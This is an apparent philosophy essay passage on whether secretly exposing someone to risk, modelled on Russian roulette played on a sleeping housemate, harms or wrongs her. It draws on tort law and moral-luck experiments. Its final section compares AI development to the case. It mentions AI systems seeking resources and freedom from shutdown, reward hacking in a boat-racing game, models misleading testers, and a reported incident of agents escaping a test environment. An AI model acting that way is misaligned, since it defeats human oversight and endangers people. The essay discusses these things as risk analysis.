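One could also say that both shocks do 100 units of harm, but that the risk has pre-empted part of it. In a familiar case of pre-emption, one gunman kills a person whom a second gunman would otherwise have killed a moment later. The first gunman plainly harmed the victim, even though she would have died anyway. Bowen notes that it isn't obvious how the comparative account should handle such cases. More importantly, he asks why the harm of a risk should overlap with the harm of the outcome at all.

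The natural explanation is that people mind being in danger only because they mind getting hurt. That would explain why danger adds no separate loss once somebody has been hurt, but it also implies that there is no separate loss when nobody gets hurt. Perry similarly argued that the interest in not being at risk derives from the core interest in not being injured, and that only setbacks to core interests are harms. If Target minds danger for its own sake, she may have lost something even though the chamber was empty, but then there is no reason why being shot would absorb that loss. It is hard to find an explanation that makes absorption reasonable and still leaves a harm in Roulette.

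### Which versions survive

The dignity account is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the odds. Placani says that the victim's dignity suffers even if somebody knows the bullet will miss. In another of her examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car blocks her view and she never fires. Placani thinks the mother is still worse off. If so, the timing of the harm is no puzzle, since it occurred when the daughter took aim. It would make no difference if a predictor knew about the car, and a guardian might reasonably want to spare the mother the affront. Perry even includes dignity among the core interests.

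Placani assumes that the agent really makes harm more likely, but her appeal to dignity works just as well without that assumption, as Beth's blank shows.

The electric shocks are a harder case for Placani. Bowen argues that if a greater risk shows greater disrespect, then the victim at 0.5 suffers the greater affront, whether or not she gets the shock. So when both victims get one, she has again suffered more harm. Placani would do better to give up absorption and accept this. If a man insults two people and then punches them equally hard, the one he insulted more viciously has arguably suffered more. The lightning case is no objection, since it involves no contempt. Bowen accepts that Threatener may have wronged the first victim more, but he denies that she suffered more harm.

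The desire account can survive in a narrow form. If Target wanted, for its own sake, that nobody gamble with her life, Shooter frustrated that desire whatever the objective odds were. Nothing had to touch Target for this to happen, just as a football fan's hopes can fail in a match on another continent that she isn't watching. But this version of the desire account has to do without absorption too. If Target only wanted to be out of real danger, we still have to ask whether a stationary cylinder with an empty chamber under the hammer put her in any.

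The accounts based on safety and on safe options do worst, because both require the danger to be real. They could still apply to the atomic gun, if their defenders accept that one of two equally injured hikers suffered more harm because she had been more likely to be struck. In the ordinary version of Roulette, anyone who thinks that Shooter harmed Target should say the harm lies in Shooter's gambling with her life.

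## Whether it matters that the victim never finds out

If Shooter harmed Target by risking her life, Target never noticed the harm, and it didn't affect what she later thought or felt. Some philosophers deny that such a thing can be bad for a person. Their opponents offer counterexamples, such as friends who mock a man behind his back or a stranger who secretly naps in somebody's bed and leaves no trace.

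### The experience requirement

The sceptical claim is that an event harms a person only if it adversely affects her experiences. Philosophers call this an experience requirement. *Death does not harm the one who dies* relies on it to defend Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us. The requirement is attractive because it ties what is good or bad for someone to what her life is like for her.

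Even if only experience matters, something you never find out about can harm you. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Jack intercepts money meant for Will, who would have enjoyed it and never learns that it existed. Will feels no pain, but his life contains less pleasure than it would have, so someone who accepts the experience requirement can agree that Jack harmed him.

Target differs from Will because the round changed none of her later experiences. If only experience matters, Shooter did her no harm, and would have done her none even if she had somehow known about the round and not minded.

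### Why discovering a betrayal hurts

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, thought that this view leaves out too much. It implies that a man suffers no misfortune when his friends betray him and people who are polite to him despise him, as long as he never suffers as a result. It also implies that an executor does not injure a dead man by ignoring his will. The original essay mentions only in brackets that counting such things as bad in themselves would explain why discovering them causes suffering. Nagel makes this an argument in a revised version, writing that on the natural view "the discovery of betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed", and not the other way round.

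Suppose a woman learns that her husband has been lying to her for twenty years. Her distress seems to be a reasonable response to something that was already bad before she found out. If the lies were bad only because finding out about them is painful, there would have been nothing to be upset about until then, and the best advice would be to calm down, which hardly anyone would tell her.

But people can reasonably be upset by things that are not bad *for them*. News of an earthquake on the other side of the world is distressing because the earthquake was bad for the people who lived there. So Nagel's argument shows at most that the betrayal was bad in some way before the woman discovered it. It could have wronged her without making her life worse.

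Jernberg's *Must harms be experienced to be harmful?* quotes Robert Nozick, who had a more direct test. He describes a happy man whose children secretly despise him, whose wife has countless affairs, and whose colleagues ridicule his work in private. Nozick asks whether anyone reading this man's biography would want such a life for themselves or their children. Most people would not, which suggests that they want real affection and not just the impression of it.

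*Death does not harm the one who dies* implies that this changes the subject. In its example, a scientist named Jed devotes his life to showing that there was once life on Mars and dies just before the mission that will settle the question. Anyone who thinks the result affects how well Jed's life went is judging his life by his desires rather than his experiences. This describes the disagreement fairly, but it gives Nozick's readers no reason to change their minds.

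### Making discovery impossible

A defender of the experience requirement can adopt a weaker version, on which a harm must be something the person *could* have experienced. The betrayed man could have walked in on his friends while they were laughing at him. Fischer (2012) responds by adding a character, White, who is ready to stop any news of the betrayal from reaching the man. No news ever comes his way, so White does nothing. The man now cannot find out, but his friends have treated him exactly as they did in the original case. If they harmed him without White there, it is hard to see how White's presence could undo the harm.

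Jernberg points out that the case works only if White is infallible. He also suspects that people who imagine it may be thinking of indirect effects, such as a wife who has grown cold or children who no longer answer the phone. He complains that Fischer defines harm as a setback to interests without saying much about what interests are.

Jernberg also reports a comparison from Fischer's later book that bears directly on Roulette. Fischer concedes that carelessly firing a gun into the air would not be wrong if the bullets were certain to evaporate before they could hit anyone. But a guarantee that a man will never find out about his friends' betrayal does not make the betrayal harmless, because his friends still damage his reputation.

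If White only made sure that Target never heard about the round, nobody would think better of Shooter for playing it. If White instead stood by with a device that would stop any bullet, and Shooter knew that it couldn't fail, the game would be little more than a tasteless prank. So if the round did Target no harm, that is because no bullet could reach her, or because none did. Her ignorance only keeps her from being frightened.

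### A nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) argues that people who care about individual sovereignty should give up Mill's principle. His best-known example appears in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017). While you are out, Ripstein enters your home using burglary keys that don't damage the locks, and naps in your bed. He brings clean, hypoallergenic pyjamas and a hairnet, and he is too light to wear out the mattress. You lose nothing, and in the version that matters here you never find out. Most people think he still wrongs you.

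Courts would agree. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case included in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man took a surveyor onto another man's unfenced land and measured part of it without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge thought this was not a trespass, but the appeal court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, however little damage it does.

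It is harder to explain why the nap is a wrong. The philosopher David Owens suggests that people have an interest in it *being* wrong for others to use their property without consent. Healey finds this unhelpful. He imagines Sally, who claims that a man singing a nursery rhyme wrongs someone on another continent because that person has an interest in his not singing it. Naming an interest explains nothing unless we can see how the singing makes anyone's life worse.

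Healey's own explanation is that privacy and autonomy give people good reason to insist on a rule against others using their beds. Ripstein breaks that rule even if he sets back none of your interests on this occasion. Healey adds that you may value control over your bed for its own sake, in which case the nap does set back an interest and counts as a harm on Feinberg's account. He has some sympathy with that idea but doubts that an act must involve such a loss to be wrong.

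The nap is good evidence that a person can have a complaint without suffering a loss or knowing about it, but weaker evidence that Target has one. Ripstein lay in your bed and the false friends broke a trust, whereas Shooter took nothing, broke no trust, and arguably changed only what could have happened. She did walk into Target's room, but the round would seem no less serious if she had aimed through an open window from the street.

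Someone might reply that Shooter did use something of Target's, because she staked Target's life. If a housemate secretly borrowed Target's grandmother's ring, staked it in a card game, won, and put it back in the drawer, Target would still have her ring, but the housemate would have had no right to gamble with it. Shooter's treatment of Target's life looks similar and much worse. But Target couldn't have worn the ring while it was on the card table, and nothing comparable happened to her life during the round.

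The owner of a bed can object to anybody who lies in it, even for a minute. The American Law Institute's *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land* describes the right that a trespasser infringes as a right to exclusive possession. It is also fairly clear when somebody has crossed a boundary. But nobody has exclusive control over the dangers they face, since their neighbours cook and drive. So we can't use the nap to work out which dangers people may impose on each other without asking.

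Nagel also thought that a person's good or bad fortune depends partly on possibilities that may or may not come about. This seems to help Target's case, but he adds that when a bad possibility fails to come about, this may be good fortune. The possibility in Roulette was Target's death, so by this reasoning she was lucky that night, although she needed the luck only because of what Shooter did.

### Learning about it years later

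Suppose Shooter moves out soon afterwards and dies twenty years later, and her sister sends Shooter's old diaries to Target, who reads about the revolver. Target would be furious, and probably shaken.

Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, predicts that if Target found out, she would feel wronged as well as think that Shooter had acted wrongly. Bowen takes this feeling as a sign that Shooter violated her rights. Nagel's reasoning also applies, since Target would be angry about something that was already bad before she opened the box. But that leaves open what was bad, and her anger would be reasonable under any of three explanations. Shooter may have set back her interests that night, or may have breached a duty to her without making her worse off. Or the diary may just show what kind of person Target had been living with, and how little that person cared about her.

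Anger doesn't require harm. In Bowen's case Plane Crash, an airline attendant takes a dislike to a passenger and refuses to let her board. The plane crashes, and everyone on it dies. If the passenger later heard about the attendant's spite, she could reasonably resent it, even though it saved her life. Her resentment would hardly be about the inconvenience at the gate. But this shows only that Target could be angry without having been harmed, and she may have been harmed anyway.

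Target's anger also can't show whether the act was a wrong or a fault. Target would resent the round played on the blanket too, and both the contractualist and the supporter of the fault view can explain that.

The late discovery also causes new trouble that we have to separate from the old. Target may start to wonder what else happened while she slept. If she and Shooter had remained friends, some of her anger would be about the twenty years of silence. That anger is easy to explain, because Shooter deceived her all that time, as the false friends in Nagel's example deceived their victim.

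A comparison that Jernberg uses for betrayal gives better evidence about harm because it concerns what someone would want for her own sake. The person chooses between two lives that feel exactly the same. In both, Target sleeps well and dies at ninety, but in one, a housemate once pulled a trigger and the hammer fell on an empty chamber. Like the guardian in Rowe's test, the chooser knows for certain that the gun won't fire.

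Some people would prefer the life without the round, perhaps because they dislike the thought of anyone treating them that way. Few would give up much for it, though many would give up a great deal to avoid the life of Nozick's deceived man. If that is right, whatever Target lost was small, and most of her anger is about something else. The comparison isn't conclusive, since it is hard to imagine a loaded revolver at one's head while feeling certain that it won't go off. People who care a great deal about dignity may also answer differently.

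### Whether Shooter should confess

Suppose Shooter wakes up ashamed the morning after the round. If she says nothing, Target will remain untroubled. If she confesses, Target will be horrified, and the confession will be the only thing that has caused Target any distress.

The experience requirement is the strongest argument for silence. A definition in *Does Victimless Damage Exist?* (Cabezas, 2020) also gives silence some support. Cabezas distinguishes between a victim as anyone on the receiving end of an action and a victim as someone who suffers the damage and is to some degree aware of it. In the second, more demanding sense, Target is not a victim until somebody tells her, so the confession would make her one. That conclusion would favor wrongdoers who are good at keeping secrets, which is a reason not to use the demanding sense when deciding whether to confess.

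Even someone who cares only about experience should hesitate to conclude that it doesn't matter whether Target finds out. In the story, Shooter never plays again, but she can't be certain that she won't. Target might want to move out if she knew about the danger, and she can't protect herself from it without knowing.

If Nagel is right, Shooter's silence spares Target the distress of finding out but also prolongs a harm she doesn't feel. Target goes on cooking and watching television with someone she believes would never hurt her. She is mistaken about something that matters to her, and Shooter is keeping her mistaken. If Shooter also wronged Target, Shooter owes her an apology, and can't apologise without telling her what for.

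Shooter may also be the wrong person to decide whether Target should know. She has already made one decision about Target's life without asking her. If Shooter now decides that Target is better off not knowing, she makes another, and she has an obvious interest in believing that silence is kinder. She can't ask Target whether she would like to know, because asking would reveal that there is something to know.

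For these reasons, a Shooter who still lives with Target should probably tell her, since Target trusts Shooter every night. The case for telling her is weaker if they lost touch decades ago and Target is now eighty-five and frail. A confession would then do little for Target's safety or friendships, and might mainly make Shooter feel better. Shooter could talk to a priest or a therapist instead.

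### Sleepers in the law of assault and battery

In common-law courts, whether people can sue over something they slept through depends on the kind of claim. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats assault and battery differently.

In civil law, an assault requires the victim to apprehend an imminent contact, meaning she expects it, whether or not it frightens her. Under section 22, a person who tries to hit or frighten someone is not liable for assault if the other person becomes aware of the attempt only after it is over. A gunman who shoots at a sleeping woman and misses therefore commits no civil assault if she sleeps through it, even if she finds the bullet hole in the morning.

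Battery requires contact, but according to the official comments on Section 18, which covers offensive contact, the victim need not know about it at the time. If a man kisses a sleeping stranger, she can sue him when she finds out. The reason given there is the affront to her dignity, which she may feel just as keenly afterwards. Placani's explanation of what is wrong with Russian roulette is close to this, but it does not require the victim ever to feel the affront.

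In Roulette, Target apprehended nothing, so there was no assault. Shooter committed a battery if she rested the muzzle against Target's temple, but not if she held it an inch away. She may also have committed trespass by walking into Target's bedroom, if Target had exclusive possession of it. So Target might be able to sue over the touch of the barrel or the entry into her bedroom, but neither claim would be about Shooter pulling the trigger.

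Battery and trespass show that the law doesn't make awareness a condition of every wrong. They don't show that Shooter wronged Target by endangering her, because both require an actual intrusion on a body or on land, so the legal analogy has the same weakness as the nap. The rule about assault doesn't count against Target either, because an assault claim protects people's peace of mind, which a sleeper keeps, and the law has other ways of dealing with people who threaten her. If a gunman misses, prosecutors can charge him with attempted murder, and many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment that could cover Shooter whether or not Target ever woke up. People who never find out don't bring civil claims, so judges have had little occasion to consider a case exactly like Target's.

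## How far the intuition can be trusted

Bowen and Smith both start from a reaction they expect their readers to share, and critics on every side test theories against similar reactions. Such a reaction is good evidence only if it is caused by something that matters. People may be outraged by Roulette because Target lost something, or because Shooter breached a duty to her. But they may also be outraged because they can't help picturing the shot. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people judge bad intentions and lucky escapes. None of the experiments below uses Roulette, but a few use similar cases.

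### Beliefs, desires and outcomes

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) had visitors to a website read short stories that independently varied three things: whether someone believed her action would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class. In some versions she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner's hand, and in some she wants that to happen. In the harmless versions, her partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight versions of each of eight stories, and each participant read one version of each. A separate group of 160 people answered each of four questions.

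This table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained. The rest came from interactions and error.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Outcomes barely affected how wrong people thought an action was. Belief also mattered more than desire, which is relevant to Shooter, who doesn't want Target to die but knows that she might. The stories don't match Shooter's case exactly, since Jenny either expects to burn her partner or expects no injury, and nobody knowingly takes a one in six chance.

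In another of Cushman's experiments, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival's salad, certain that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. The rival has no such allergy and eats the salad unharmed, and nothing in the story suggests that he ever learns of the attempt. Of 200 people who read this version, about 80 per cent gave the runner some time in prison. But the seeds could never have hurt the rival, so the runner put nobody in danger, and the case is closer to Beth's blank cartridge than to Roulette.

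In a second version, the rival dies anyway, because the salad contains hazelnuts and he is allergic to them. The runner's plan is just as malicious and ineffective, yet the share of people who gave him no punishment rose from 19.5 to 34.5 per cent. In a repeat with 100 people per version, it rose from 16 to 45 per cent. Cushman suggests that a death leads people to look for its cause, and that some of them stop considering what the runner meant to do once they see that he didn't cause it. If so, people might go easier on Shooter if Target had died of a stroke the same night, although no theory of Roulette gives them a reason to.

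Smith argues that one sign Shooter infringed Target's rights is that she could deserve severe punishment. This sign is weakened by the fact that people's views about punishment depend partly on accidents that have nothing to do with the offender. People also condemn the runner, who exposed his rival to no real risk, so a wish to see Shooter punished may show only that they think she is culpable.

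### Comparing a lucky and an unlucky agent

Cushman's participants never saw two versions of the same story, so they couldn't ask themselves whether luck should make a difference. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, showed people both versions of a story in which a mother leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath while she answers the phone. In one version she comes back five minutes later and finds him drowned, and in the other he is still standing there and then enjoys his bath.

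When 196 people each read only one of the stories, they judged the unlucky mother more harshly. The gap was 0.44 standard deviations for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. (Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.) Another 95 people read both stories, and most of them treated the two mothers alike. 89 per cent gave identical ratings for wrongness and 87 per cent for blame, but only 64 per cent did for punishment. A second pair of stories, about toymakers who don't test their paint for lead, gave similar results with 320 people, at 89, 83 and 55 per cent.

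The boy who survives is in much the same position as Target. He was in real danger, came to no harm and is too young to understand what might have happened. In a further study with 566 participants, those who read only his story still rated the wrongness of his mother's conduct at 5.17 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The lucky toymaker's case is different because his paint contains no lead, so the children who play with his puppets were never in danger from it. Most people judged his conduct just as wrong as that of the toymaker whose puppets killed three children.

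These results support the judgement that Shooter acted wrongly. People who think about luck directly mostly decide that it doesn't change how wrong an action was, so the empty chamber is no reason to take the judgement back. But the same results make it hard to use that judgement as evidence about Target. If people find an action equally wrong whether the children died or were never in danger, we can learn very little from their verdict about what happened to the children. The participants rated the mother and the toymaker, but nobody asked them whether the boy by the bath had been harmed or wronged.

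There are other reasons for caution. The participants were Americans recruited online, those who compared the mothers always read about the drowning first, and both stories involve carelessness rather than gambling with someone's life for fun. Kneer and Machery also disagree with Cushman about blame. In their studies, judgments of blame follow the same pattern as judgments of wrongness, not punishment. This may be because Cushman asked how much "blame" the agent deserved, while they asked how "blameworthy" she was. If that difference in wording can change the answers, a survey about Target would have to use "harmed" and "wronged" very carefully.

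### Hindsight and the odds

Kneer and Machery also looked at why the outcome affects the judgments of people who read only one story. People who read that the boy had drowned put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for those who read that he was fine. Those who read about the drowning also thought the mother should have been more aware of the danger, and this explained at least part of why they judged her more harshly.

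Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, followed this up in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. In the first experiment, some of the 169 participants read that the river stayed low, and others read that a flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. They also assigned her more blame, by 0.70 standard deviations, and more punishment, by 1.18. When 84 other people saw both endings side by side, these gaps fell to 0.49 and 0.63, and about four in five rated a flood as practically equally likely in both versions.

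Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the outcome's effect on perceived probability is a bias, because most people stop judging the probabilities differently once they see that the two stories differ only in how they end. Others are less sure, because a flood is some evidence that a flood was likely. Nobes (2023) discusses whether hindsight bias or a more rational updating of judgements better explains such results.

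A sceptic about Roulette can't make much use of this bias. Shooter's gun didn't fire, so people influenced by that outcome should underestimate the danger and think better of her, yet they are still outraged. The same goes for what Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes as "backwards inference", in which people work back from an outcome to what the agent was thinking. A harmless click ought to make Shooter's state of mind look less sinister.

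Hindsight bias should also have little effect on judgments of this case. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, asking people to estimate the chance of a flood before they learned the outcome did not remove the bias. Having an expert state the odds reduced the bias most. Here, readers can work out the odds themselves, because the revolver has one bullet and six chambers.

But people could make a different mistake with the one in six chance. It is relevant to what Shooter was willing to do, while whether Target's life went worse may depend only on which chamber the hammer struck. Someone who has been thinking about the odds to judge Shooter might, without noticing, also use them to judge how Target's life went. We can't tell from these experiments whether people do this, because none of them measured judgments about the person at risk.

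### Finding a victim in a harmless wrong

Research on supposedly harmless wrongs bears more directly on that person. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported in 2014 that people perceive victims even in acts described as harmless. They explain this with the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people understand wrongdoing through a template of an agent who acts and a victim who suffers as a result. *The theory of dyadic morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017), a later statement of the theory, argues against the idea that people intuitively recognise harmless wrongs.

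If the theory is right, a reader who decides that Shooter did something terrible will tend to see Target as suffering, even though the chamber is empty. The feeling that Target was harmed would then come from the judgement that Shooter acted wrongly, so it could not support that judgement.

Other psychologists have resisted the theory. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admired the simplicity of an earlier version but thought it might not account for several documented features of moral judgement. Critics writing for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, accuse Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch" between a weak claim and a strong one. In the weak claim, harm includes almost anything, including spiritual damage and damage to groups and institutions. Harm is easy to find in every wrong if the word covers that much, but finding it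 gives little support to the strong claim, which uses a narrower sense of harm.

The same ambiguity affects Roulette. Someone who says that Shooter harmed Target may mean that Target's life went worse, or only that Shooter did something bad to her. The first meaning supports the view that risk itself is harmful, whereas Hurd's critics and even some of her supporters could accept the second. Roulette also differs from the acts usually called victimless because Shooter aims the gun at a real person, but a reader who thinks Target was injured may be imagining the injury.

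### Three ways to explain the reaction away

A debunking explanation accounts for a belief in a way that would work equally well if the belief were false. Philosophers can offer at least three such explanations for the reaction to Roulette, and each casts doubt on different parts of that reaction.

Readers may not fully accept that nothing happened. The story rules out a second round and any later discovery, but in real life anyone who lived with such a person would remain in danger, and readers may keep worrying about that even after agreeing to ignore it. This mainly undermines the judgement that Target was harmed. It does little to weaken the judgement that Shooter acted wrongly, which hardly depends on outcomes, or the judgement that she wronged Target, since people can have a legitimate complaint about a broken promise that did them no harm.

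A defender of the harm view can correctly reply that Placani and Stefánsson fully understand the stipulations and still think that someone in Target's position can suffer harm. But Hurd understands them too and disagrees. The loss also seems to shrink when people compare two lives that feel identical, a comparison that makes the stipulations hard to forget, and this counts against the defender.

The second explanation is that people are judging the practice rather than the single round. A habit of playing roulette on sleeping housemates would kill about one victim in every six rounds, so everybody has good reason to hate it. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish between negative feelings about what an action causes and negative feelings about the action itself. Someone might recoil from the thought of pulling a trigger beside a sleeper's head, whatever happens next. This explanation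 threatens both the claim that Target was harmed and the claim that she was wronged, because a practice's killing people doesn't show that she lost anything in this round or has a complaint of her own. Shooter would still have acted wrongly, since taking a one in six chance of killing somebody for fun is enough to make an act wrong.

One reply is that recoiling from an action is different from judging that it wrongs someone. An actor who puts a prop gun to a colleague's head and pulls the trigger moves almost exactly as Shooter did. Audiences may wince, but they don't conclude that he wronged the colleague. Contractualists have a better reply because they can accept the explanation. They assess general principles, so for them judging the practice is the right way to judge the round. Defenders of the harm view can't say this, because a principle against a practice doesn't make any particular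 victim worse off.

The third explanation, that people read harm into any wrong, is the most damaging to the harm view. If readers would have called Target harmed whatever the truth about her wellbeing, their judgement is no evidence that she was. This is not a problem for Placani if she accepts that Shooter harmed Target *by* wronging her, but it is for anyone who wants to explain the wrong by the harm. The explanation might also undermine the judgement that Target was wronged, if people who see an act as wrong assume that someone was wronged as readily as they assume that someone was harmed. But they don't seem to do this every time. Most people can think it disgraceful to smash a unique fossil without believing that any particular person has been treated unfairly.

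### The experiment that is missing

Philosophers disagree about whether a person was harmed or wronged if they were exposed to a risk, escaped it and never knew about it. The studies described here leave out this question, though it would not be hard to include.

Participants would read one short story and answer separate questions. Did Shooter act wrongly? Does Target have a complaint that other people don't have? Was Target harmed? Did her life go worse in any way than if Shooter had stayed in her own room? Comparing answers to the last two questions would show how many people use "harmed" to mean "treated badly". Participants would also say in their own words what happened to Target and whether she ever found out. If people who get this wrong are much more likely to see harm, the first debunking explanation gains support.

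Besides roulette, the experimenters could use the stories of the blanket and the sleepwalker, which separate Shooter's fault from Target's danger, and the story of the rotten branch over Target's tent. They would also need a plain wrong that does no damage, such as the neighbour's forgotten promise to water the garden. To test the second explanation, half the participants could read that roulette on sleepers is a craze that has killed dozens of people, and the other half that nobody has ever done it before or will again. A little over a hundred people per story would give a four in five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Kneer and Machery found for blame. A second group should see the stories side by side, since people's answers change when they can compare them.

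If people say that the forgetful neighbour harmed Target about as often as they say it of Shooter, they are probably inferring harm from wrongdoing. If they see harm in Roulette and under the branch but not in the garden, that would suggest they value safety for its own sake, as Stefánsson's account needs. If they see harm in Roulette and in the round played on the blanket, but not under the branch, that would fit Placani's appeal to dignity. The answers about complaints would matter most to the fault view and its rivals. If people think Target has as strong a complaint about the round played on the blanket as about the one played on her in bed, the danger itself adds little to her grievance. Smith and Bowen would then have to explain why so many people think she has a complaint when no bullet could have reached her.

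## How AI development resembles the secret gun and how it differs

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Russell has studied AI for over forty years and co-wrote one of its standard textbooks. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, has also spoken of "playing Russian roulette with humanity" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

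Roulette has no counterpart to governments. We would have to add a landlord who knows about Shooter's game and does nothing. But Russell's charge makes sense only if the companies are doing something like what Shooter did.

In his comparison, the bullet is the possibility that AI systems take control and destroy human civilisation along the way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain why some people expect this. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a very capable system with a goal might try to get them. Its goal might also be one its makers never intended. Developers once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A far more capable system with an equally unintended goal might compete with people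 for resources and win. Critics reply that future systems may not have goals in this sense, or that engineers will learn to control them. Bales and colleagues claim only that the arguments make catastrophe plausible.

### What the companies do and what Shooter did

Shooter plays because the round is dangerous, and without the bullet there would be no thrill. AI companies don't need the danger, and would presumably build the same systems without any risk of catastrophe if they could. In this respect they are more like Finkelstein's pilot, who flies passengers in a plane with a neglected engine because he wants to get somewhere.

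Many AI developers know about the risk, as Shooter does. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary is more like a Shooter who thinks the revolver is a toy.

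The benefits also differ. Shooter gets some excitement and Target gets nothing, whereas AI may bring new medicines and faster economic growth, which people who never agreed to the risk could share. Roulette would be a closer match if Target were ill and the other five chambers held darts carrying a cure. Many experts expect AI to turn out well. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent expected a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity. Another 19.4 per cent expected a somewhat negative effect, and 9.7 per cent an extremely negative one.

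Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström notes that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the developer has even more reason for restraint than the driver, because the possible loss grows from four lives to eight billion. Whether that is right depends on how good the best outcome would be and how much of it people would lose by waiting. If slower development would bring the same medicines with less danger, hurrying gains the companies only time. That time matters too, since people who are ill now may not live to see a medicine that arrives ten years late.

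The benefits of AI development don't necessarily go to the people who bear the risk. A shareholder may become rich while a farmer without internet access gains little, but extinction would kill them both.

Another difference is that Shooter acts alone, so Target would have been perfectly safe if she had stayed in her own room. If one AI company stopped, its competitors would carry on. Russell believes that the heads of the main companies all want to disarm but can't do it "unilaterally", because their investors would get rid of them. Similarly, if several housemates each owned a revolver, each could correctly point out that putting hers down would leave Target in nearly the same danger. But if they all put down their revolvers, Target would be safe.

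It is also unclear which step in AI development corresponds to pulling the trigger. Häggström focuses on the decision to release a new model, but NDTV mentions an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and attacked another AI firm. A dangerous system could therefore do damage before anyone decides to release it.

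Finally, AI developers are in danger too. In ordinary Russian roulette, players point the gun at their own heads. Shooter pointed it only at Target, whereas a developer who risks human extinction points it at herself and everyone else. This gives her a reason for caution that Shooter lacked. But she chose to take part, and may become famous or very rich if things go well.

Developers may be in less danger than other people from disasters short of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because the people best placed to reduce a risk are not the ones who would suffer most from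 it.

### Estimates of an unknown risk

Anyone who watched Shooter load the revolver could calculate Target's chance of dying from the number of bullets and chambers. The risk from AI can't be calculated this way because nobody knows the equivalent numbers. It is also difficult to assess the risk by examining the models. Häggström argues that developers can never test a model in every situation it will meet, and that a clever enough model could mislead its testers about what it can do.

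Researchers have asked experts instead. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisation AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent at least a 25 per cent chance.

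A one in six chance is 16.7 per cent, which happens to fall between the two means. But a minority of respondents with very high estimates pulls the mean up. The median answer in the newer survey is about one in ten, equivalent to one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver.

In the question, "disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone is alive but people no longer control what happens to them, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies. The question also sets no date, and Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one of the surveys and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it does not specify how the extinction would happen.

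Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on the answers. In the newest survey, researchers estimated that machines would have an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that it would not be possible to automate every *occupation* until 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. These estimates concern dates rather than dangers, but they give little reason to expect the same people to be precise about dangers, which are harder to estimate.

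The estimates also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and got replies from about 10 per cent, and its sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent, but people who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Answer | Reported by |
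|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio.hu |
| Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% | Saeri and colleagues |
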